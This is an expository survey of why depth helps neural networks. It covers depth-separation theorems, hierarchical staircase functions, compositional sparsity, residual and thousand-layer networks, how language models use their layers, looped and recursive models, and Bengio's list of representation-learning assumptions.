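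The general proof also applies to other targets. A depth-3 network can approximate any function with a limited slope, including the sensitivity of the output to each weight. If one of these sensitivities were noticeably correlated with the target, some depth-3 network would be too. So if no depth-3 network weakly approximates the target, the gradient is tiny, and gradient descent makes no real progress in any polynomial number of steps, however deep the network.

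The theorem assumes that each training step uses the exact average over all inputs and that the units are smoother than ReLU. It does not cover training on single examples, where specially designed networks can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. The width of its depth-3 networks may also grow exponentially with the number of input variables, so the result is informative mainly when there are few of them.

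The theorem does not rule out a learnable benefit of depth for functions that shallow networks can approximate roughly but not well. Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, found an early example, a function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it. For d-dimensional inputs from a suitable distribution, a network with one hidden layer needs a number of units exponential in d to get its mean squared error below a constant times d^(−4). Gradient descent learns this function efficiently if the network's output passes through one more non-linear function, even when the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights. The gain comes from a single extra non-linear step, so it does not show that training can use many layers.

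### Products of pairs, fours and eights

Ren and colleagues' functions do use many layers. Each input is +1 or −1, so a product of inputs is +1 if an even number of them are −1 and −1 otherwise. The product of all the inputs is therefore their parity. For eight inputs, the simplest deep quadratic function is

f(x) = (1/√3)·[ ½·(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)·(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ].

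Each level multiplies two results from the level below, which is why the functions are called quadratic. Take the input (1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1). The products of the pairs are −1, 1, 1 and −1, the products of the fours are −1 and −1, and the product of all eight is 1. The function's value is (0 − 1.41 + 1)/√3, or about −0.24. The factors in front of the brackets give each level a third of the function's variance.

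Deep quadratic functions can also pair the variables differently, for instance x₁ with x₅. There are 315 deep quadratic functions for eight inputs and about 639 million for sixteen, and the learner is not told which one it has to learn.

The learner can find out which products appear in f by averaging. Over random inputs, any product of different variables averages to 0, and the square of a product is always 1. The average of f(x)·x₁x₂ is therefore the coefficient of x₁x₂, which is 0.29, and the average of f(x)·x₁x₃ is 0. By testing all 28 pairs, the learner finds the four that appear in f. It then tests the six products of two of these pairs and finds two that appear in f, each with a coefficient of 0.41. Finally, it tests the product of those two, which has a coefficient of 0.58, so it finds the whole function in 35 tests.

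If the target were only the last term, the parity of all eight inputs, a partly correct guess would give the learner no feedback, as with the sparse parities in the section on kernel machines. The learner would have to search the 255 possible products, a number that roughly doubles with each additional input. In the deep quadratic function, the learner can use the shorter products to find out which longer ones to try.

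The pairs also satisfy Malach and colleagues' requirement. With 1,024 inputs there are ten levels, so a shallow network that computes only the pairs accounts for a tenth of the variance. This share is inversely proportional to the number of levels, so it shrinks slowly as the number of inputs grows.

### Staircase functions

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, had already shown that networks can climb from simple terms to complex ones. Their example was

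x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀,

with 20 further inputs that have no effect. They trained a ReLU network with five layers of width 40 and shortcut connections around its layers, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent. It learned the function almost perfectly, starting with the short products and ending with the long ones. With the same settings, it made no progress at all when the target was only the last product.

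Abbe and colleagues call a function a staircase function if, for every product of two or more variables in it, the function also contains that product with one variable removed. The coefficients must also be neither very small nor very large. They proved that a network trained layer by layer learns any staircase function with polynomially many terms in polynomial time. They conjecture that gradient descent on ordinary networks cannot learn a staircase whose shortest products are already long. Another kind of algorithm can learn such a staircase by starting from the product of all the inputs and removing one variable at a time.

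A staircase adds one variable per step, so it needs 1,023 steps to get from a single variable to a product of 1,024, while a deep quadratic function needs ten. Ren and colleagues define a wider class, the hierarchical staircase functions, in which each new term can be a product of up to a fixed number of earlier terms or single inputs.

Some members of this class resemble useful programs. Suppose an input a selects one of two others, y when a is 1 and z when a is −1. The result equals

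½y + ½z + ½ay − ½az,

in which the last two terms build on the first two. With k selecting inputs, the same idea gives a lookup in a table of 2^k entries. The class also contains decision trees that use each variable no more than once.

### Training one layer at a time

Ren and colleagues learn these functions with a network in which each layer receives the original inputs and the products that the previous layer kept. With eight inputs, a layer receives up to 15 values and forms every product of at most two of them, which makes 121 candidates. Each candidate has a weight that starts at zero.

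The algorithm goes through the candidates once, changing one weight at a time by gradient descent to bring the layer's weighted sum closer to the full target. It sets very small weights back to zero and passes on only the products with non-zero weights. Then it moves to the next layer with new examples. In the eight-input case, the first layer finds the products of two inputs, which leaves two thirds of the variance unexplained. The second layer also finds the products of four, which leaves one third, and the third finds the product of all eight.

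The same product can appear more than once. In the third layer, x₃x₄ appears as the product of two inputs and again as x₁x₂ times x₁x₂x₃x₄, because squares equal 1. The first copy already fits that part of the target, so no error remains for the second copy to correct and its weight stays at zero. If the duplicates kept nonzero weights, their number would grow from layer to layer and they would fill the network.

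With 1,024 inputs, each layer tests about 2.1 million candidates, compared with the 2^1024 possible products. Ren and colleagues prove that the network's size, the number of examples and the running time all grow polynomially. The guarantee on examples is very loose, though, because the number required grows faster than the tenth power of the number of inputs.

This is far from ordinary training, which changes all the weights together in a network whose units take weighted sums. Ren and colleagues convert their network to that standard form only after training. They propose extending the result to normal architectures and training as the next step. The staircase experiment is some evidence that this could work, although it involved one small network and products of at most ten variables.

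### Why shallow networks fail

The result also includes a lower bound for networks with a fixed number of layers and a width that may grow as any power of the number of inputs d. Once d is large enough, every such network that satisfies Ren and colleagues' conditions has a root-mean-square error of at least 1/4 on every deep quadratic function. For comparison, always answering 0 gives an error of 1.

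The proof replaces the network with a polynomial. A polynomial of fairly low degree can closely approximate a smooth unit over the range of values the unit normally receives. Composing polynomials multiplies their degrees, but with a fixed number of layers the final degree stays far below √d, where d is the number of inputs. Over random ±1 inputs, a polynomial of degree k is uncorrelated with any product of more than k variables, so the network's polynomial cannot capture products of √d or more variables. With 1,024 inputs, √d is 32, and six of the ten levels consist of products of 32 or more variables.

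The units must be smooth. Tanh, the sigmoid and GELU qualify, but ReLU does not, because its slope jumps at zero. The weights must also be small enough that no layer stretches a vector by more than d raised to a tiny power. Standard random starting weights satisfy this condition when neighbouring layers have similar widths.

Without the limit on weights, the bound fails completely. Ren and colleagues' own conversion of the deep network uses a unit that computes

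cos((π/2)·(k − sum of k inputs)).

The number in the inner brackets is twice the number of inputs that are −1, so the cosine equals the product of the k inputs. One hidden layer with one such unit for each term computes the deep quadratic function, using 1,023 units for 1,024 inputs. The unit for the longest product has a weight vector of length (π/2)·√1024, or about 50, and this length grows with the number of inputs. The deep network never stretches a vector by more than a factor of about 5, whatever the number of inputs. A shallow ReLU network can also compute the function exactly with at most 11,263 units for 1,024 inputs, since it can represent the parity of s bits with s + 1 units.

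In this theorem, extra layers replace large weights and sharp units. That is still relevant to learning because gradient descent takes a long time to reach large weights, but nobody has proved that ordinary training of a shallow network would fail here for that reason.

The bound also applies only when the number of inputs, d, is enormous. If a network has three hidden layers and each may double the length of a vector, the condition on the weights holds only when d is above 2^24,576. The theorem therefore describes a trend as the number of inputs grows and sets no limit on networks that could be built.

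### Compositional sparsity

Every step in a deep quadratic function combines only two values. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, argue that this property, more than depth itself, lets deep networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, calls a function compositionally sparse if it consists of at most polynomially many parts in the number of inputs, each with only a few inputs of its own.

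According to the theorem, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−d) adjustable parameters to approximate a function with limited slopes to within ε. If the function consists of two-input parts, a deep network with the same pattern of connections needs on the order of d/ε².

Take a function of eight inputs with seven parts in three levels:

f = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) ).

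Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1 and no part's output changes by more than the larger of the changes in its two inputs. To get a final error of at most 0.1, we can approximate each part to within 1/30. Each level adds at most 1/30 to the errors it receives, so after three levels the total is at most 3/30. A grid with 30 steps in each direction has 900 cells, so a part needs about 900 parameters and the whole network about 6,300. A method that ignores the structure has to cover all eight dimensions together, which takes 10^8 cells even with only 10 steps in each direction. These figures leave out constant factors.

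Smoothness can compensate for missing structure. If the function has d inputs and m bounded derivatives, the shallow network needs only about ε^(−d/m) parameters. For eight inputs and eight derivatives, that is 1/ε. With a thousand inputs, however, few functions would be smooth enough to keep the number of parameters this small.

The figure ε^(−d) is the best possible for the class of all functions of d variables with limited slopes, but a shallow network may do much better on a particular function made of small parts. Poggio and colleagues say that a gap between deep and shallow networks is proved only for certain examples, including those of Telgarsky and of Eldan and Shamir. In *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, which lists the AI model GPT-5 as a co-author, Poggio (2025) gives the product of eight variables as another example and says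 without proof that a shallow network needs exponentially many units for it. But if the variables are all +1 or −1, nine ReLU units in one hidden layer are enough.

Poggio and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with two five-layer convolutional networks, one with the usual shared weights and one with separate weights for each position. Both did much better than networks in which every unit saw the whole image, including one with five layers. Small patches, rather than shared weights, therefore explained most of the advantage on these photographs, as the theory suggests. However, this is only one dataset, and the networks also differed in size.

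Small parts can also reduce the number of training examples needed. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem by Bauer and Kohler showing that the rate at which a deep network's error falls as examples are added depends on the number of inputs to each part, not on the total number of inputs. Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, prove similar bounds for deep networks with a limit on the size of their weights.

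### An assumption that excludes very little

Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. Each step of a program changes a few memory cells according to the contents of a few others. Writing out all the steps of a program that runs in polynomial time therefore gives a polynomial number of parts with about three inputs each. Danhofer and colleagues consider this generality a strength of the theory, since it could explain why deep networks succeed at such different tasks.

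It also makes compositional sparsity a weak prior. The assumption rules out only functions that no efficient program computes, and no practical learner could use those anyway. It does not separate learnable functions from unlearnable ones. Parity and the pseudorandom functions from the previous section both have two-input parts. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986 that, if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, no efficient algorithm can learn every function with a polynomial-size circuit from examples. Danhofer and colleagues accept that compositional sparsity is not enough for efficient learning.

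The bound of d/ε² holds for a network whose connections match or contain the function's structure. The person building the network usually does not know that structure, and the same function can have several, so the learner must find one. Danhofer and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can do this alone. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) proposes a method that learns the connections from data together with the rest of the network.

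Another option is to train on examples of each part, not only of the final answer, so that a learner can learn the parts separately. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) reports that Amit Daniely proved a result of this kind for deep networks in January 2026. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, helps for the same reason.

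Learning deep quadratic functions requires no extra labels, because their intermediate products are terms of the target itself and so affect every answer the learner sees. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that the real problems on which deep networks succeed may have a similar structure, with simple terms that share variables with the harder ones, but they don't measure how common this is.

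## Very deep networks in practice

The theorems in the last two sections concern functions designed to favor deep networks. Researchers have to test whether extra layers help with photographs, robots and text. Until 2015, stacking more than twenty or thirty layers often made a network perform worse, even on its training data.

### Residual connections

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained "plain" convolutional networks, in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. On CIFAR-10, a network with 56 layers had a higher training error than one with 20. Overfitting cannot explain this, because an overfitted network does well on its training data. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its 20 layers and letting the other 36 pass their input on unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that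 solution. The same problem appeared on ImageNet, where training three times as long did not help.

It is hard for a plain layer to learn to pass its input on unchanged. To copy 64 non-negative numbers, a layer of 64 ReLU units needs 64 weights of exactly 1 and 4,032 weights of exactly 0. If all its weights are 0, it outputs only zeros, whatever the input.

He and colleagues added a connection that carries the input x around a block of two or three layers and adds it to their output F(x):

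y = x + F(x).

With all weights at 0, a residual block outputs its input x unchanged, so training only has to find a correction to x. A regularizer that penalizes large weights therefore pushes the block towards preserving its input, whereas it pushes a plain layer towards erasing it.

The connections have no weights, so plain and residual networks of the same depth have the same number of parameters. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that each network misclassified.

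| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 34 | 28.5% | 25.0% |

At 18 layers, residual connections only made training faster. A 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one without the connections but better with them, and a 152-layer residual network reduced the error to 21.4%. On CIFAR-10, the error fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110, but rose again to 7.93% with 1,202. He and colleagues attributed the rise to overfitting, because the largest network fitted its training images almost perfectly.

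"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also reports that layers in residual networks usually produce smaller outputs than layers in plain ones, and that these outputs shrink further as networks get deeper. This default preference for many small adjustments differs from the assumption that lets a deep network represent the sawtooth with few units, since each fold of the sawtooth can move a number by as much as 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A residual block can still represent a fold.

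### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and observing the results. The neural networks used for this usually have two to five layers, and most earlier attempts to add more brought little benefit. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used up to 1,024 layers, with a residual connection spanning each block of four. They trained simulated robot arms, four-legged "ants" and humanoids to reach given goals without demonstrations or hand-made rewards.

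Contrastive reinforcement learning trains a critic and an actor. The critic converts a situation and an action into one list of numbers and a goal into another. It uses the distance between the lists to judge whether the action leads towards the goal. It learns from the agent's own attempts, by learning to distinguish a state the agent reached later in the same attempt from states in other attempts. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

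The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal. The score improved on all ten tasks between 4 and 64 layers, and the table shows five of them.

| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

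Performance often jumped at a particular depth. For the ant in the big maze, the jump came at 8 layers. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, the humanoid's score jumped at 64 layers, and with 256 it learned to vault over the wall. The humanoid improved further at 1,024 layers, but only the critic was that deep. The actor had 512 layers because its training became unstable with more.

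Depth was also a better use of parameters than width. In the basic humanoid task, a network with 8 layers of 256 units beat one with 4 layers of 2,048 units, although the wide network had many times more parameters.

In one maze, the ant had to start by moving away from its goal to get around a wall. A critic with 4 layers rated positions roughly by their straight-line distance from the goal, ignoring the wall. A critic with 64 layers had learned a representation that reflected the shape of the maze, and its ratings followed the corridor. Smoothness in the coordinates is misleading here because two points on opposite sides of a wall have similar coordinates, but the ant has to walk a long way to get from one to the other.

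Deeper networks also collected better data. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on data gathered by a third network, the collector. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow, because it had explored too little.

These benefits depend on the method. SAC, an established algorithm that learns from a reward for reaching the goal, gained nothing from more than 4 layers. With its usual small networks, it still did about as well as the 64-layer contrastive method in both humanoid mazes. In the U-shaped maze, it trained in 3 hours, compared with 47 for the contrastive method. Depth also mostly did not help when learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts, and in two of three such tasks performance fell drastically between 4 and 64 layers.

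### Do language models use their depth?

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most are transformers with dozens of layers and residual connections throughout. For each token, the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream, and every layer reads this sum and adds its own contribution. Researchers can therefore skip a layer by leaving out its contribution and measure what changes.

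In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of the 80-layer model Llama 3.1 70B on arithmetic word problems. If later layers build on the results of earlier ones, skipping a layer should disrupt the layers after it. This happened in the first half of the model. In the second half, skipping a layer changed the prediction of the current token but had little effect on what later layers computed and almost none on the tokens that followed.

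Csordás and colleagues also converted the residual stream into a prediction after every layer, as though the model ended there. From about the middle layer onwards, these predictions became steadily more like the final one. They conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the probabilities of the next token, using information that the first half has already gathered.

Harder questions did not change this pattern. To answer "In which country was the author of this book born?", a model must identify the author before it can look up the country. If it combines these steps across layers, questions with more steps should rely more on later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no such shift, either for questions with more steps or for harder mathematics problems, but they used only 20 examples per level and could have missed a small effect.

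In another test, they looked for computations that only a deeper model performs. They fitted linear maps that predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth, such as a third of the way through each model, matched best. The larger model seems to spread similar work over more layers.

Later studies mostly agree. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that larger models have more layers that build new features, but that the share of such layers stays stable. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not have significantly more of them. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the model then did clearly worse. By this test, all 12 layers of a small model were effective,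 but only 18 of 32 in a model with 2.56 times as many parameters. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division of work in protein sequence models.

Refinement still improves predictions. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) compares most layers to an ensemble whose errors partly cancel, like those of the trees in a random forest. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 language models and found that deeper ones tended to score better even after controlling for other measures of size. But this benefit differs from the one in the depth separation theorems, where each layer has to transform the previous layer's output.

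Some evidence does point to composition. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) found that removing a single layer tended to do more damage on sentences with nested clauses than on sentences with clauses side by side. In four of six models, accuracy dipped when the removed layer came from one particular stage of processing, which may be where the models work out sentence structure. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the first token of a multi-token fact needs more layers than the rest of the answer, so the depth a model uses varies. Csordás and colleagues also cite work in which removing half the layers hardly affected scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test but lowered scores in mathematics.

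The training data may partly explain the shallow pattern. Much of the text a language model must predict is uncertain, and the later layers may be used mainly to match its probabilities. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. The models used more of their depth for the answers when they did not also have to predict the questions. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly.

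### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends its residual stream through one block of layers several times. In the notation of Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a survey of such models, each pass computes

h_(r+1) = F(h_r),

where h_r is the state after r passes and F has the same weights every time. Four passes through six layers execute 24 layers but store only six.

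The model still assumes that the answer takes several steps, and now also that every step uses the same operation. Some problems fit this very well, such as finding the shortest way out of a maze. The exit starts at 0 and every other open cell at infinity. In each round, every cell takes 1 plus the smallest number among its neighbours, unless its own number is already smaller. After 100 rounds, every cell within 100 moves of the exit has its correct distance. A looped network can store this rule once, while an ordinary network has to learn it separately in every layer and cannot run more rounds than it has layers. The sawtooth network, which uses the same weights for every fold, is an even simpler case.

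A looped model does more computation than an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, which makes a fair comparison difficult. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares its looped model with two ordinary transformers, one with the same number of parameters and one that does about as much computation per token as three passes of the looped model. All three were trained on the same data. The table gives their scores in percent.

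| Test | Ordinary, 1.4 billion parameters | Looped, 1.4 billion, three passes | Ordinary, 3.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.5 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 |

With equal computation, looping almost made up for the smaller number of parameters on arithmetic and reading, but not on commonsense. This makes sense if repeated steps help a model work something out, while facts and associations must be stored in weights. The looped model needs less storage, but it made four passes during training and so took 1.4 times as much computation to train as the large ordinary model.

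In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) measured the value of a pass more systematically by training 116 models that each executed 20 layers per token, some of them looping a block two, four or eight times. Running a block r times reduced the loss about as much as r^0.46 separate blocks would. Four passes therefore reduce it about as much as 1.9 blocks, although they require as much computation as four. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as an ordinary one with a billion. On mathematics word problems, the looped and ordinary models did not differ consistently. The exponent depends on the design, and rose to 0.65 when two parallel residual streams carried information between passes.

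Their looped models had fewer parameters than the ordinary ones with the same computation, which might explain why they did worse. *SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, removes this difference with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many small subnetworks. Adding subnetworks therefore adds parameters but almost no computation. The researchers made the looped model narrower to offset the computation of its extra passes and gave it more subnetworks to restore its parameter count. They also closely matched the two models' memory use for earlier tokens. The looped model then reached the same loss as the ordinary one with 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation, and its advantage was largest on computer code.

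The best design looped only the middle half of the layers, and two passes worked better than three or four. This supports a weak version of the assumption, in which some steps share an operation while the first and last layers keep their own.

Results at equal computation also depend on the task. Le and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Saunshi and colleagues, who compared a model with 24 separate layers to one that applied 12 layers twice. The looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematics problems, against 29.3 for the ordinary model, but was worse at predicting ordinary text. Six layers applied four times did about as well on mathematics as the ordinary model, and four layers applied six times did 4.5 points worse. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) made a similar comparison on small artificial tasks. On questions that require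 several linked steps, four passes through six layers scored 0.957 and a stack of 24 layers scored 0.737, but on a task with logic circuits the two did not detectably differ. *Loo-P beyond Language* (2026) reports that its looped models matched or beat ordinary ones on training loss for images but remained behind for text.

A looped model can also make more passes after training. Le and colleagues give the example of Huginn, whose HellaSwag score rose from 58.5% with 8 passes to 64.7% with 16, but only to 65.2% with 32. Its speed fell from 726 tokens per second to 380 and then 201.

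### Small recursive models

The strongest results for repeated layers come from puzzles. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced Sudoku-Extreme, a test with only 1,000 training puzzles, all very hard. *Less is More* (2025) presented a simpler recursive network with 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. It solved 87.4% of the Sudoku test puzzles, and a version with attention solved 85.3% of a set of hard mazes. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) reports that a network that answers in a single pass solved none of the Sudoku puzzles.

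Shared weights seem to explain part of this success. In a repeat of the Sudoku experiment, *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 84.1% for the model with shared weights and 69.8% for a control without them. Sharing limits the functions the network can express, so the higher score suggests that the restriction matches the task, in which a person also applies the same few rules repeatedly.

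The training data contain another strong assumption. *Less is More* trained its network on 1,000 shuffled versions of each Sudoku, all of which still obey the rules. This teaches the network that, for example, swapping two digits throughout a puzzle does not change its logic. The small number of original puzzles therefore understates how much knowledge went into the training.

ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, each with its own hidden rule, fits the assumption less well. The 7-million-parameter model solved 44.6% of the first version and 7.8% of the harder second one. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* lists 75.0% and 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model from Google. The two models were tested on different sets of puzzles, and Gemini was trained on vastly more data, so the scores do not isolate the effect of recursion. The same paper lists 0% on Sudoku-Extreme for every language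 model it includes, but those scores come from the 2025 papers and are weak evidence about current models.

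## The 2013 list: ten general assumptions

*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists ten assumptions about the world, including smoothness and depth, that are not specific to any one task but should help with the whole AI-set. The list is usually dated 2013, when a journal published the review.

| Assumption | Claim about the world | One way to build it in | A case where it fails |
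|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Similar inputs usually have similar outputs | Gaussian kernel | Parity, where changing any bit changes the answer |
| Multiple explanatory factors | Several separate causes produce the data, and what holds for one mostly holds whatever the others are | Features that can each be on or off independently | Two medicines that help separately but harm together |
| Hierarchy | Abstract concepts consist of simpler ones | Several hidden layers | Arbitrary facts, such as phone numbers |
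| Semi-supervised learning | Some causes that shape the inputs also determine the labels | Training on unlabelled data first | A pension age, which leaves no trace in people's ages |
| Shared factors across tasks | Different tasks depend on overlapping sets of causes | Hidden layers that several tasks share | A task that needs the lighting, after training that taught the network to ignore it |
| Manifolds | Data lie near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the input | Auto-encoder | Photographs full of dense texture |
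| Natural clustering | Each category has its own region, with few examples in between | Boundaries where examples are rare | Categories that divide a continuum, such as "tall" |
| Temporal and spatial coherence | Observations close in time or space mostly belong to the same category | Penalty on features that change quickly | A cut in a film |
| Sparsity | Only a few possible causes matter for any one observation | Penalty that pushes most features to zero | Body height, which depends on thousands of genes at once |
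| Simple dependencies | In a good representation, factors relate to each other simply, usually linearly | Linear output layer | The step from a company to its chief executive in two language models |

The entries overlap. Bengio and colleagues view many of them as ways to help a learner separate the factors of variation.

### Ten prototypes and ten lines

The assumption of multiple factors leads to a distributed representation, in which many features can be on at once and each feature helps to describe many different inputs. A counting argument shows its advantage. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane. A learner with ten prototypes assigns each point to the closest one, which divides the plane into ten regions. Another learner draws ten lines and records which side of each line a point lies on. These ten yes/no features form a distributed representation.

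The first line divides the plane in two. Each new line crosses every earlier line at most once, so the earlier lines cut the k-th line into at most k pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Ten lines therefore divide the plane into at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions. Each line takes three numbers to specify (two weights and a constant), only one more than a prototype.

With three input dimensions, the lines become planes, and with more they become hyperplanes. N hyperplanes in n dimensions divide the space into at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n) regions, where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of N.

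| Input dimensions | Regions from ten prototypes | Most regions from ten flat boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 56 |
| 3 | 10 | 176 |
| 5 | 10 | 638 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

Bengio and colleagues state that a number of parameters proportional to N can produce up to 2^N regions. Reaching 2^N requires at least as many input dimensions as features. In a plane, the number of regions grows only as about N²/2, and Hanin and Rolnick found the same growth in two-dimensional slices of trained networks. The manifold assumption also lowers the count. If all the data lie on a flat two-dimensional surface, ten boundaries cut that surface into at most 56 regions, however many input variables there are.

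The benefit for learning comes from reusing the features. Suppose each photograph of a face has ten yes/no attributes, such as whether the person wears glasses or has a beard. A learner that uses prototypes needs a separate prototype for each of the 1,024 combinations, and at least one example to place each prototype. A learner with a feature for glasses can use every photograph to find the boundary between faces with and without glasses, and can then recognize glasses in a combination of attributes it has never seen.

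A single output unit on top of the ten features cannot label the 1,024 regions in every possible way. There are 2^1024 ways to give the regions yes/no answers, and the unit can express fewer than 2^100 of them. It cannot express the parity of the ten features, for example. The saving in examples thus depends on the strong assumption that the answer follows from a weighted sum of the features.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) extends the counting argument to language models. It proves that the number of features a layer can store as directions, and later layers can read out linearly, may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. The small overlaps between them add up, so this works only if few features are active at a time, which is the sparsity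 assumption.

### Semi-supervised learning: when unlabelled data help

Unlabelled examples are usually much easier to obtain than labelled ones. The semi-supervised entry in the list is the assumption that a representation that helps to model the distribution of inputs, P(X), also tends to help to model the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X).

This can be false. The joint distribution of inputs and labels is

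P(X, Y) = P(X)·P(Y|X),

and unlabelled examples carry information only about P(X). If the two factors on the right have nothing to do with each other, unlabelled examples are useless. Suppose the input is a person's age and the label is whether the person is above the pension age. After a "no" for a 60-year-old and a "yes" for a 70-year-old, the threshold could be anywhere in between, and a million further ages without labels would not narrow it down.

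Handwritten digits are different, because the digit that someone intends to write largely determines the shape. P(X) is then a sum of ten parts, one for each digit:

P(X) = P(Y=0)·P(X|Y=0) + … + P(Y=9)·P(X|Y=9).

A learner that finds these parts in the unlabelled data needs labels only to name them.

Self-training is one way to use this structure. Suppose unlabelled points lie 0.01 apart from 0 to 0.6 and again from 0.8 to 1, and the true boundary is in the gap. The only labels are "no" at 0.1 and "yes" at 0.9. A learner that gives each point the label of the nearest labelled point puts the boundary at 0.5 and gets the points between 0.5 and 0.6 wrong. A self-training learner first labels the points right next to the two labelled ones, treats these guesses (pseudo-labels) as correct, and continues with their neighbours. It can reach every point in steps of 0.01 without crossing the gap of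 0.2, so it gets every point right. If the points were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two sets of pseudo-labels would meet at 0.5, wherever the true boundary was.

*Unlock the Power of Unlabeled Data in Language Driving Model* (2025) lists pseudo-labelling and consistency regularization as the two usual families of methods. Consistency regularization trains a network to make the same prediction for two altered versions of an unlabelled input, such as a photograph and a slightly shifted copy. Another approach is to pre-train a network on unlabelled data and then continue training it on labelled data. *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025) describes this approach as strong but expensive.

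Pre-training one layer at a time started the revival of deep networks in 2006. By 2013 it had become less important, because researchers had found starting weights and units that let them train deep networks with labels alone. Bengio notes in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) that this worked especially well with many labels. Pre-training later returned on a far larger scale with language models, which learn to predict raw text before they learn any particular task.

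*Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) tested whether image networks pre-trained on millions of pictures still benefit from unlabelled pictures for a new task. They do, but only with a method designed for them, which combines pseudo-labels from several pre-trained networks and adjusts only a small share of the parameters. Pre-training may already provide much of what the older methods gained from unlabelled data.

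### Shared factors: do different networks find the same structure?

Semi-supervised learning is a special case of sharing factors across tasks, in which modelling the inputs counts as one of the tasks. The usual way to build in the assumption that tasks share factors is to let several tasks use the same hidden layers. Suppose 100 tasks have the same 1,000 input variables, and all the answers depend on the same ten weighted sums of them. Separate linear predictors need 100,000 weights. A network with a shared layer of ten units needs 10,000 weights for that layer and ten for each task, or 11,000 in total. Examples from every task help to set the shared weights, and a new task adds only ten weights to learn.

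Early support came in 2011, when representation learning methods won two competitions in transfer learning, where learners apply what they learned on some tasks to others. But a shared representation is useful only if it keeps the factors that later tasks need. Nobody knows in advance which factors will matter, so Bengio and colleagues recommend separating as many as possible and discarding as little information as is practical.

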